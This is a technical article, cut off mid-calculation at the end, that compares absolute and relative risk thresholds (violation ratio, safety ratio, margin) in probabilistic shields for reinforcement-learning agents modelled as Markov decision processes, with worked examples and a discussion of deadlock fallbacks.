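# Absolute and relative risk thresholds in probabilistic shields for Markov decision processes

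## Markov decision processes, shields and the risk of an action

A probabilistic shield is software that blocks an agent's action when the action is too likely to lead to a state that a safety specification forbids. Researchers in formal verification developed such shields mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward by trial and error and the agent's errors can do damage. Every probabilistic shield needs a threshold for acceptable risk. An absolute threshold is a fixed probability, such as 5%. A relative threshold depends on the risk of the safest action available at that moment, so a 5% risk may be allowed in one situation and blocked in another.

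### States, actions and bad outcomes

The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, a probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over next states. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The states are the cells of a grid, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and a southwest wind is the source of randomness. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches the cell above with probability $p$, and the wind blows it into a building with probability $1-p$.

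A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, based on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, every event, such as a crash within 20 steps, has a definite probability. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so a shield has to work without knowing the policy.

A bad state is one that the agent should not reach, according to the safety specification. In the drone grid, the bad states are the cells with buildings. A specification can also be more complex than a list of places, such as "Reach the target within 30 minutes", an example from Könighofer and colleagues. In that case, a standard construction adds the elapsed time to the state, so that breaking the rule still means entering a bad state.

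The horizon is the number of future steps over which the shield counts risk. An infinite horizon tends to make the risk values useless, because an accident with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen, which gives every action a risk of one. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. The mission time or the expected battery life is a natural finite horizon.

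A short horizon has a drawback too, since the shield can miss dangers further ahead. Jansen and colleagues put a shield with a horizon of ten steps on an agent learning to play Pac-Man, where the bad states are collisions with ghosts. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, the shielded agent won 7% of its games, and with four it won none. They explain that ten steps of foresight are too few to keep Pac-Man from being encircled before it can finish the game.

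### What a shield does

A shield is a component, independent of the agent's policy, that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Its construction also ignores reward, so engineers can drop from the model everything that does not affect safety. For example, which dots Pac-Man has eaten affects the score but not the chance of a collision. By leaving the dots out, Jansen and colleagues cut the model of one maze from roughly $10^{50}$ states to roughly $10^{12}$.

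A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions and gives the agent a list of the rest. A post-shield allows a safe choice and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced both arrangements for reinforcement learning, under the names "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding.

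Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Some common algorithms have versions that can. Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has finished learning, but when the shield replaces a proposed action during training, it is unclear which action should be credited with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the proposed action or giving it the reward that followed. Under either scheme, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

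For thresholds, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield hardly matters. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to turn one kind into the other. A pre-shield can offer exactly the choices that a given post-shield would leave alone, and a post-shield can replace any choice that a given pre-shield would not have offered. Both need a test that sorts the actions in a state into allowed and blocked.

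### Computing the risk

That test starts from the action risk $r(s,a)$, the probability of reaching a bad state within the horizon after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if every later action is the safest one. The lowest available risk, $r^{\ast}(s)$, is the smallest action risk among the actions available in $s$.

Each quantity depends on the other, one step further on. Write $r_h$ for the risk over $h$ steps. A bad state has $r^{\ast}_h(s) = 1$ for every $h$, and any other state has $r^{\ast}_0(s) = 0$, since with no steps left nothing more can go wrong. For a state that is not bad and a horizon of at least one step,

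$$r_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r^{\ast}_{h-1}(s'), \qquad r^{\ast}_h(s) = \min_a r_h(s,a).$$

The calculation, called value iteration, therefore runs backwards from the bad states. The first pass gives a positive risk to actions that can reach a bad state in one step, the second pass carries that risk back to the preceding states, and the table is complete after $h$ passes. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. We omit the subscript $h$ from here on.

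Take one value. An action leads to a bad state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a state whose lowest available risk is 0.02. Its risk is

$$r(s,a) = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0298.$$

If the only other action in $s$ has a risk of 0.05, then $r^{\ast}(s) = 0.0298$.

For all but the smallest models, people do this calculation with a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes an MDP and a property and computes the probability that the property holds. PRISM and Storm are the two that recur in this literature. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a Python library built on Storm. The user supplies the model and one line, `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, which requests the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and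 stores the results in a table. The shield applies its threshold only when it looks up a risk in the table, so two shields with different rules can share one table, and changing the rule requires no new model checking.

Some papers use the probability of staying safe instead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same backward recursion to compute the highest probability of staying safe for $h$ steps after action $a$, which equals $1 - r(s,a)$. The two forms are interchangeable for a fixed limit but not for a relative rule, because the ratio of two risks generally differs from the ratio of the corresponding safety probabilities.

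### The safest continuation

The risks in the table assume that every later action is the safest one, so the actual probability of a bad outcome can be much higher. For the action with risk 0.0298, the calculation uses 0.02, the risk of the safest action in the next state. If that state also offers an action with a risk of 0.30 and the agent takes it, the probability of a bad outcome is at least $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.307$, about ten times the figure in the table. The table gives the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after the action, but an agent pursuing reward may not choose the later actions that achieve it.

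The opposite convention assumes the worst action at every later step. An example from Heck and colleagues shows how much the two conventions can differ, even in a tiny MDP. In the initial state, action α leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a second state, while action β always leads to the second state. From there, the probability of a bad outcome is 0.1 under the safest continuation and 0.19 under the worst.

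| First action | Safest later actions | Worst later actions |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Worst-case values bound the risk whatever the agent does next, whereas $r(s,a)$ bounds it only if the agent then acts as safely as possible. Jansen and colleagues considered building shields on worst-case values but warned that such a shield may be too restrictive for the agent and may leave some states with no allowed action. In the table, a limit of 0.15 allows β under the safest-continuation values but blocks both actions under the worst-case values, even though an agent that starts with β can keep its risk down to 0.1. This happens because worst-case values include the risk from mistakes the agent might make later, even those a shield is meant to prevent.

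Most probabilistic shields measure an action's risk by assuming the safest continuation. This is consistent with shielding as long as the shield never blocks the safest action in any state, because the safest continuation is then still available to the agent. Jansen and colleagues prove that, for their shield, action risks are the same in the MDP with the shield as in the MDP without it. What a shield can guarantee about a whole run depends on whether it also makes the agent follow the safest continuation.

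The definition also ignores past risk. An agent that has just survived ten risky actions has the same $r(s,a)$ as an agent that reached the same state without taking any. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly describes its shield as allowing an action if the threshold is still attainable "when ignoring past risk".

### Classical shields and the problem of chance

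The first shields for reinforcement learning did not use probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the MDP with a coarser model that records only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. They treated the environment as an opponent in a game, free to pick any possible outcome. Solving this game also works backwards. It starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds each state from which the opponent can force the agent into the set, until no more can be added. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie inside that region.

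One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, which could fill the tank from any level above 93. It blocks the action even if the inflow almost never reaches 2 litres per second.

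A classical shield allows every action whose risk $r(s,a)$ is zero over an unlimited horizon and blocks all others. This rule works well where zero risk is attainable. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield never violates the specification, provided the model correctly describes what can happen. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking it would make a violation possible no matter what the agent did afterwards.

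The classical shield has two problems when outcomes depend on chance. First, many states have no action with zero risk. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves erratically, and any sensor fails now and then. Second, the shield cannot rank unsafe actions. In cell 4A of the drone grid, flying east always hits a building, while flying north hits one only if the wind interferes, say 5% of the time. The classical shield classes both moves as unsafe and cannot prefer flying north. Heck and colleagues address this by extending the classical shield to allow only the safest actions, those with $r(s,a) = r^{\ast}(s)$, which always leaves at least one. This rule is still very strict. If two actions have risks of 0.0298 and 0.0299, the shield blocks the second no matter how much better it is for the task.

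Even where zero risk is attainable, requiring it can rule out nearly every other action. Könighofer and colleagues trained drones in a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. They measured risk over 20 steps and compared limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Under either positive limit, the drone learned a route between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone's route. Under the zero limit, it had to go all the way around the buildings, which was the longest path of any, and it ended with a lower reward. This was a demonstration on a single small grid, so it doesn't show how often a zero limit has this effect. In general, though, the more widely chance is spread over a model, the fewer actions have a risk of exactly zero.

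Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields in response to both problems. They wrote that classical shields can restrict an agent's exploration, and that a policy satisfying them may not even exist. They proposed tolerating violations that occur with small probability and using a model checker to compute the probabilities. They argued against fixed limits on this probability because in some states all actions carry a large risk while one of them is still relatively safe. Könighofer and colleagues, an overlapping group of authors, used a fixed limit in the drone experiment five years later. Both shields start from the same table of action risks, but the first compares $r(s,a)$ with $r^{\ast}(s)$, the lowest risk the agent could achieve from state $s$, while the second compares it with a number chosen in advance.

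## The absolute rule and three versions of the relative rule

A shield that compares an action's risk with a number chosen in advance follows the absolute rule. With a bound $\lambda$, it allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$r(s,a) \le \lambda.$$

A comparison with $r^{\ast}(s)$ is less clear-cut, because "too far above the lowest available risk" could refer to a ratio or to a difference. The literature contains both, and for the ratio, some papers divide risks while others divide probabilities of staying safe. Several papers also describe their rule in words that fit one version and define it by a formula that fits another.

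### The absolute rule

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, applied the absolute rule to a simulated car turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. At each step the car can brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. They write the safety specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and attach a minimum probability to it. The probability that a collision never occurs should be greater than 0.99, so the risk should be below $\lambda = 0.01$. They count risk over an infinite horizon, which is workable for a manoeuvre that ends.

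An advantage of an absolute bound is that people can discuss it without referring to the model. Bouton and colleagues suggest that regulators or government agencies could supply these bounds, and a regulator can demand a collision probability below 1% without knowing which states the MDP contains. Even Jansen and colleagues, who argue against absolute thresholds for shields, use an absolute number to describe what a user might want. They write that a sensible specification for an autonomous taxi may restrict the probability of a collision to 0.5%, but no fixed setting of their own rule corresponds to that bound.

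Jansen and colleagues offer the absolute rule as an alternative to a relative one, but only for shields that use worst-case values. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer it as an alternative for the usual action risks, with the safest action as the fallback. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* both use the absolute rule as their main rule and write $\theta$ for the bound.

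### Two ratios and a margin

Jansen and colleagues compare risks by division. Their shield has a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le r^{\ast}(s).$$

For a positive $\delta$, the violation-ratio rule allows actions with risk up to $r^{\ast}(s)/\delta$, where $r^{\ast}(s)$ is the risk of the safest action in state $s$. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with $\delta = 0.9$, up to about 11% riskier. With $\delta = 1$, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$, it blocks nothing.

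The violation-ratio rule can also be read as allowing an action if at least a share $\delta$ of its risk is unavoidable. Suppose an action has a risk of 0.10 and the safest action has a risk of 0.06. The agent cannot get below 0.06, so 60% of the first action's risk is unavoidable, and the rule allows that action for any $\delta$ up to 0.6.

In *Online Shielding*, Könighofer and colleagues use the same formula but calculate the risks during the run. They test this on a two-player version of the game Snake. While a snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each route the snake could take from the next junction. The other snake may make random choices in the meantime, so each risk is an average over the positions that other snake could reach.

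Averaging risks can change which actions a relative rule allows. Suppose the other snake is equally likely to reach either of two positions. Turning left has a risk of 0 if the snake reaches the first position and 0.2 if it reaches the second, and these risks are swapped for turning right. Both turns have an average risk of 0.1, so the rule allows both for every $\delta$. If the shield recalculates once the other snake has committed to a position, one turn has a risk of 0 and the rule blocks the other for any positive $\delta$. Könighofer and colleagues propose recalculating after each decision by another agent, if there is enough time before the junction.

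Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, trained agents to cross slippery grids without falling into pits. The agents started without a model, and the researchers repeatedly learned an MDP from the agents' experience and built a new shield from it. They state that they construct shields by the approach of Jansen and colleagues, and they keep the names "val" and "optval" for the value of an action and the best value in the state. However, in their paper a value is the probability of staying safe, whereas in the earlier paper it is the probability of a violation. Their shield therefore follows the safety-ratio rule, which allows an action if

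$$1 - r(s,a) \ge \rho \cdot \bigl(1 - r^{\ast}(s)\bigr).$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the best achievable safety that an action must preserve. If the safest action gives the agent an 80% chance of staying safe and $\rho = 0.9$, every allowed action must give it at least a 72% chance.

Tappler and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 and a horizon of two steps. On a tile where some move carries no risk of a fall within two steps, their shield also allows moves with a risk of up to 5%. With the same factor, the violation-ratio rule would allow only moves with no such risk. Copying the factor from one paper into the other paper's formula would therefore produce a very different shield.

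*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, also defines probabilistic shields by the safety ratio and uses them to protect pedestrians from a simulated self-parking car. The thesis includes a proof that such a shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it overrides an agent only where every other shield that enforces the same condition would too. This is no reason to prefer the safety ratio to the other rules, because the proof relies on the condition depending only on the current state and action. The other rules share that property, so the same argument works for them as long as every state has at least one allowed action.

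The margin rule limits the difference between two risks. It allows an action if

$$r(s,a) \le r^{\ast}(s) + \varepsilon.$$

The difference $r(s,a) - r^{\ast}(s)$ is the avoidable part of the action's risk, and $\varepsilon$ caps it. This rule gives the same result for risks and for safety probabilities, because subtracting both numbers from 1 does not change the distance between them.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines this rule exactly, with margin $\kappa$, but uses it only as a fallback in states where the absolute bound allows no actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* has a similar fallback, which allows all actions within $\kappa$ of the action closest to the bound. Every action in such a state is too risky, so the action closest to the bound is the safest, and this fallback is also a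 margin rule.

The published conditions compare as follows.

| Work | Published condition | Rule | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | $\delta \cdot \text{val} \le \text{optval}$, with risks as values | Violation ratio | $\delta$ |
| Könighofer and colleagues, *Online Shielding* | The same | Violation ratio | $\delta$ |
| Tappler and colleagues | $\text{val} \ge \lambda \cdot \text{optval}$, with safety probabilities as values | Safety ratio | $\rho = \lambda$ |
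| Cano Córdoba | The same, in different notation | Safety ratio | $\rho = \lambda$ |
| Bouton and colleagues | Safety probability $> \lambda$ | Absolute | Risk bound $1 - \lambda$ |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Safety probability $\ge 1 - \theta$ | Absolute | Risk bound $\theta$ |
| The same, as a fallback | Safety probability $\ge$ highest safety probability $- \kappa$ | Margin | $\varepsilon = \kappa$ |

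The symbol $\lambda$ is especially easy to misread. For Bouton and colleagues, $\lambda = 0.99$ allows only actions with a risk below 1%, but in the absolute rule as Jansen and colleagues write it, the same value would allow almost any action.

### Wording that does not match the formulas

In their introduction, Jansen and colleagues write that the shield blocks an action if it "increases the probability of a safety violation by more than a threshold", which describes a margin. But in the same passage they say that a high $\delta$ makes the shield stricter, which is the opposite of what a high margin does. They also mention falling back on the safest action when no action satisfies the threshold, but if the threshold is a ratio and $\delta$ is at most 1, the safest action always satisfies it.

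Either reading can allow an action that the other blocks. Suppose $\delta = 0.5$, the lowest available risk is 0.01 and an action has a risk of 0.30. The increase of 0.29 is within a margin of 0.5, but the formula blocks the action because half of 0.30 is more than 0.01. Now suppose $\delta = 0.1$, the lowest available risk is 0.2 and an action has a risk of 0.9. The increase of 0.7 exceeds a margin of 0.1, but the formula allows the action because a tenth of 0.9 is less than 0.2.

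Later papers repeat the margin wording. In *Online Shielding*, Könighofer and colleagues describe unsafe actions as those that increase the probability of a violation by more than a relative threshold, but they define the shield by a ratio of risks. Tappler and colleagues call an action unsafe if its safety value is lower than the best one "by some threshold", but they multiply by the threshold instead of subtracting it. Their description is nearly right for low risks if the margin is taken to be 0.05. For example, if the lowest available risk is 0.1, their factor of 0.95 allows risks up to 0.145, and a margin of 0.05 allows risks up to 0.15. Using 0.95 itself as the margin would produce a shield that blocks almost nothing.

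An example in the thesis contradicts the thesis's own formula. Cano Córdoba sets the factor to 1/2 and supposes that the safest policy reaches a bad state with a probability of 10%. He then counts an action as safe enough if the agent can still avoid the bad states with a probability of 20%. Under the formula, an allowed action must leave at least a 45% chance of avoiding them, which is half of the safest policy's 90%.

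Perhaps "avoided" is a slip for "reached". An action with a 20% risk does satisfy the formula, but so does any action with a risk of up to 55%, which makes 20% an odd example. Under the violation-ratio rule with $\delta = 1/2$, 20% is exactly the limit, twice the lowest available risk. The example probably illustrates the rule of Jansen and colleagues, whose definitions the thesis adapts. The thesis still uses the safety ratio in its definition of a shield and in its proofs.

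### The argument for a relative rule

Jansen and colleagues' argument against absolute thresholds concerns dangerous states, where even the safer action has a large risk. If the two actions in a state have risks of 0.4 and 0.9, a bound of 0.05 rejects both, although the second is more than twice as dangerous.

Könighofer and colleagues add that other states offer actions that are certain to stay safe within the horizon. A fixed bound can be too lax in these states. For example, a bound of 0.05 allows an action with a risk of 0.04 even when the agent could avoid all risk. They also point out that relative rules have the practical advantage of never blocking the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

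The argument about dangerous states is sound, but a fallback to the safest action removes much of the problem. The argument about safe states is harder to settle, because an avoidable risk may be worth taking. Jansen and colleagues themselves suggest that accepting small risks in the short term may allow efficient exploration and limit risk in the long term. More importantly, neither argument is a reason to choose one relative rule over another. Both are reasons for the limit to depend on $r^{\ast}(s)$, but neither establishes how quickly the limit should rise.

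### How far above the safest action each rule reaches

All four rules set a ceiling on $r(s,a)$ that is the same for every action in a state. The distance from $r^{\ast}(s)$ to that ceiling is the rule's reach, the largest avoidable risk that it permits. For the safety ratio, a rearrangement of the definition gives a ceiling of $1 - \rho(1 - r^{\ast})$, and subtracting $r^{\ast}$ leaves

$$1 - \rho(1 - r^{\ast}) - r^{\ast} = (1-\rho)(1 - r^{\ast}).$$

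The other formulas follow in the same way.

| Rule | Ceiling | Reach above $r^{\ast}$ | Reach as $r^{\ast}$ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $\lambda$ | $\lambda - r^{\ast}$ | Shrinks, and is negative above $\lambda$ |
| Violation ratio | $r^{\ast}/\delta$ | $r^{\ast}(1/\delta - 1)$ | Grows |
| Safety ratio | $1 - \rho(1 - r^{\ast})$ | $(1-\rho)(1 - r^{\ast})$ | Shrinks towards zero |
| Margin | $r^{\ast} + \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | Stays constant |

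A ceiling above 1 has the same effect as a ceiling of 1, since no risk exceeds 1. The formulas for the violation ratio assume that $\delta$ is positive and below 1.

The three relative rules differ in how their reach, the gap between the ceiling and the lowest available risk $r^{\ast}$, changes as $r^{\ast}$ rises. The reach grows under the violation ratio, shrinks under the safety ratio, and stays the same under the margin. The safety ratio's ceiling still rises with $r^{\ast}$, but more slowly than $r^{\ast}$ itself. With $\rho = 0.9$, its reach is 0.1 where the safest action has no risk, 0.06 where that action has a risk of 0.4, and 0.01 where it has a risk of 0.9.

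The violation ratio behaves strangely when the lowest available risk, $r^{\ast}$, is near either end of the scale. When $r^{\ast} = 0$, the rule blocks every action that has any risk, for every positive $\delta$. In such states the shield is a classical shield over a finite horizon, even though Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields to tolerate small risks. Very small positive values of $r^{\ast}$ have much the same effect. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $r^{\ast}$ at one in a million, the rule blocks an action with a risk of ten in a million.

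How much this matters depends on the environment. If all the danger lies beyond the horizon, every action has zero risk and the rule allows them all. The problem occurs in states where some actions have no risk and others have a little, such as when a ghost in Pac-Man is close enough to pose a risk but the player can still escape.

Lowering $\delta$ does not help in these states. Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening, which reduces $\delta$ when the agent stops making progress and restores it once progress resumes. In a state with $r^{\ast} = 0$, the ceiling stays at zero for every positive $\delta$, and at $\delta = 0$ the rule allows every action. So no value of $\delta$ allows a risk of 0.001 in such a state while blocking a risk of 0.2.

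The rule is loosest in the most dangerous states, and it stops blocking anything once $r^{\ast} \ge \delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a lowest available risk of 0.5, it allows an action that is certain to end in a bad state. The safety ratio, for any positive $\rho$, never allows such an action while a safer one exists. The margin rule allows it only when the lowest available risk is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Jansen and colleagues do provide an override that restricts the shield to the safest actions in particularly critical situations. This amounts to setting $\delta = 1$ temporarily, but someone must decide which situations are critical.

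The loosening also fits poorly with their argument for relative thresholds. If every action in a state is dangerous but one is relatively safe, the shield should presumably steer the agent towards that action, but the violation ratio gives the agent more room to choose something else. The margin rule is easier to defend if every bad outcome is equally harmful, because an extra five percentage points of risk then add the same expected harm in any state, as long as the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

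Jansen and colleagues also allow $\delta$ to depend on the lowest available risk in each state. This removes most of the differences between the rules. If $\delta = r^{\ast}/(r^{\ast} + \varepsilon)$, the ceiling becomes $r^{\ast} + \varepsilon$, which is the margin rule. If $\delta = r^{\ast}/\lambda$, the ceiling becomes $\lambda$, which is the absolute rule wherever $r^{\ast} \le \lambda$. Both substitutions fail at $r^{\ast} = 0$, where they give $\delta = 0$ and allow every action. A designer who wants to permit small risks in such states needs a different formula.

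### The four rules in three states

A small example shows how these differences affect which actions an agent can take. State A has a completely safe action, one with a tiny risk and one with a substantial risk. State B has no safe action, but all its risks are low. In state C, every action is dangerous. Each cell gives the rule's ceiling and the number of actions it allows.

| State and action risks | Absolute, $\lambda = 0.05$ | Violation ratio, $\delta = 0.5$ | Safety ratio, $\rho = 0.9$ | Margin, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
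|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0, 0.001, 0.2 | 0.05, two | 0, one | 0.10, two | 0.05, two |
| B: 0.02, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.05, two | 0.04, two | 0.118, three | 0.07, two |
| C: 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.05, none | 0.8, two | 0.46, one | 0.45, one |

In state A, where the agent is safe, the violation-ratio rule is the only one that blocks the action with a risk of one in a thousand, which has a reach of 0.001. In state C, where the agent is in serious danger, it is the only one that allows the action with a risk of 0.5, which has a reach of 0.4. The absolute rule allows nothing in state C, so a shield that uses it needs a fallback there.

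Some of the differences in the table come from the chosen parameters and others from the rules themselves. The safety ratio allows a third action in state B only because $\rho = 0.9$ is fairly loose. With $\rho = 0.95$, its ceilings in the three states would be 0.05, 0.069 and 0.43, and it would allow exactly the same actions as the margin rule. For low risks, the safety ratio's reach is close to $1 - \rho$, so it is hard to distinguish from a margin with $\varepsilon = 1 - \rho$. As the lowest available risk rises, the safety ratio becomes stricter relative to that margin.

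No choice of $\delta$ makes the violation ratio agree with the margin rule in this way. Allowing the action with a risk of 0.001 in state A requires $\delta = 0$, which allows every action in every state. Allowing only the safest action in state C requires a $\delta$ above 0.8. The ceiling in state B would then be below 0.025, so the rule would block the action with a risk of 0.03. Raising $\delta$ to restrict actions in dangerous states therefore also adds restrictions in safe ones.

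Giving the two ratio rules the same factor does not make them equally strict either. If both factors equal $\delta$, the ceilings coincide at

$$r^{\ast} = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

Below that value the violation ratio has the lower ceiling, and above it the safety ratio does. For a factor of 0.95, the two ceilings cross at a lowest available risk of about 0.49, so the violation ratio is the stricter rule in every state where the agent has a better than 51% chance of staying safe.

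### Whether absolute shields are always stricter

Cano Córdoba claims that shields with an absolute threshold are more restrictive than shields with a relative one. He compares them using the same number $f$ for both. The absolute rule allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least $f$, and the relative rule allows it if that probability is at least $f$ times the highest achievable one. Because no probability exceeds one, every action that passes the absolute test also passes the relative test.

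His example uses $f = 0.6$ and a state where the safest action gives a 75% chance of staying safe. The absolute rule requires a 60% chance, and the safety ratio requires only 45%, so the maximum allowed risks are 0.40 and 0.55. In general, these limits are $1 - f$ and $1 - f + f r^{\ast}$. They are equal when the safest action's risk, $r^{\ast}$, is zero, and the gap between them widens as $r^{\ast}$ grows.

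The claim depends on using the same number in both rules. Suppose a designer compares a safety ratio of $\rho = 0.9$ with an absolute risk bound of 0.15 instead of 0.10. At $r^{\ast} = 0$, the safety ratio allows a risk of at most 0.10, so it is stricter than the absolute bound, and it stays stricter until $r^{\ast}$ reaches about 0.056. Similarly, the absolute rule is never looser than the margin rule if $\varepsilon = \lambda$, because $r^{\ast} + \lambda$ is at least $\lambda$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the margin rule is stricter in every state where $r^{\ast} < \lambda - \varepsilon$.

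For the violation ratio, the claim fails whatever the numbers. Its ceiling $r^{\ast}/\delta$ is below $\lambda$ whenever

$$r^{\ast} < \delta\lambda.$$

For any positive $\delta$ and $\lambda$, this includes every state with a completely safe action. State A is a counterexample, since the absolute rule allows the action with risk 0.001 and the violation ratio blocks it. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the stricter rule switches at $r^{\ast} = 0.025$. State B lies below that point, with a ceiling of 0.04 under the violation ratio and 0.05 under the absolute rule, but none of its actions has a risk between the two, so both shields allow the same actions there.

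Cano Córdoba also argues, more modestly, that an absolute threshold is properly restrictive in the more critical states. This holds against all three relative rules. The absolute ceiling stays fixed while every relative ceiling rises to one as $r^{\ast}$ approaches one, so for any bound below one, the absolute rule is the strictest once $r^{\ast}$ is high enough. For example, replacing an absolute bound of 0.05 with a violation ratio of 0.5 would lower the ceiling in states where the lowest available risk is below 2.5% and raise it where that risk is higher.

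## When every available action is risky

Under the absolute rule with bound $\lambda$, a shield blocks every action in a state where $r^{\ast}(s) > \lambda$, because even the safest action's risk exceeds the bound. Researchers in formal verification call a state with no available actions a deadlock. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), an earlier version of *Online Shielding*, notes that a fixed threshold may cause deadlocks. Bouton and colleagues likewise say that nothing in their driving shield prevents the car from reaching a state where no manoeuvre meets the bound. The car keeps moving in such a state, so the designer has to decide in advance what it should do.

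There are four common options. The system can stop or hand over to a person, the shield can allow only the safest action, it can allow actions that are nearly as safe, or the designer can raise $\lambda$.

### Stopping and handing over

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a sequence of responses for a robot whose safety checks reject every candidate movement. The robot first performs a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. Next, it can reverse to the last position where it had an admissible movement, or search for new movements. As a last resort, it asks a person to take over by remote control. The paper's shield checks fixed limits, such as stopping distance and joint range, instead of probabilities, but an MDP shield could use a similar sequence.

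The sequence assumes that the robot can brake safely in every state where it operates. If an MDP likewise had a braking action whose risk never exceeded $\lambda$, the absolute rule would always allow at least one action.

The assumption that stopping is safe is false for many systems. Another vehicle may hit a car that stops in the middle of an intersection, and a drone that hovers is still exposed to the wind. Stopping therefore belongs in the model as an action with its own risk. Bouton and colleagues include hard braking, at 4 m/s², among the car's four ordinary actions and calculate its collision risk just as they do for accelerating. If braking has a risk of 0.2 and accelerating out of another car's path has a risk of 0.1, braking automatically in an emergency would double the risk of a collision.

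Handing control to a person can also be risky, because the system may keep moving until the person responds. The model should include that delay and what can go wrong during it.

When the robot searches for new movements, it considers more candidates, varies them more widely, and plans over a shorter horizon. The first two changes can help because the robot initially checks a sample of only 8 or 16 candidates. The shorter horizon can let a movement pass simply because the shield checks less of the future. A typical MDP shield already checks every action, so only the shorter horizon would have any effect there. Shortening the horizon would lower the calculated risks without making the agent safer, much like raising $\lambda$.

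Stopping also delays the robot's progress. Zhong and colleagues point out that a system that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful. They therefore require developers to report how often the robot resorts to each response, alongside its collision rate.

A shield that calculates risks at runtime can also fail to finish before the agent has to act. Könighofer and colleagues give no worst-case computation time for their method and limit its use to settings where the agent has an alternative such as waiting. Here too, the designer has to check that waiting is safe enough.

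### Allowing the safest or nearly safest actions

The most common fallback is to allow only the safest action. Könighofer and colleagues, Cano Córdoba, and Bouton and colleagues propose this for shields with an absolute bound. In Bouton and colleagues' algorithm, the agent usually takes the allowed action with the highest estimated reward and occasionally tries a random allowed action. When no action meets the bound, the agent follows the safest policy, both during training and afterwards.

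When several actions tie for safest, the shield of Heck and colleagues chooses among them in proportion to the probabilities the agent gave them. If two actions tie and the agent gave them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the shield rescales these to 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent gave every tied action a probability of zero, the shield chooses among them uniformly.

This fallback takes the least risk possible according to the model, but the agent loses its freedom to pursue reward and learns little about the alternatives. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's reward estimates will be inaccurate in the parts of the model that it avoids during training. They argue that the final policy is still reliable because the safest policy chooses the actions there. That is a reasonable defence if the agent rarely enters such states. It is weaker if the agent spends much of its time in them, because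 a policy that ignores reward then chooses many of its actions.

A short horizon can also make the safest action a poor choice. Suppose a drone is in a windy area where hovering carries a 1% chance of a crash at each step. Flying out carries a 3% chance of a crash, after which the drone is safe. Over three steps, the risk of hovering is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.0297,$$

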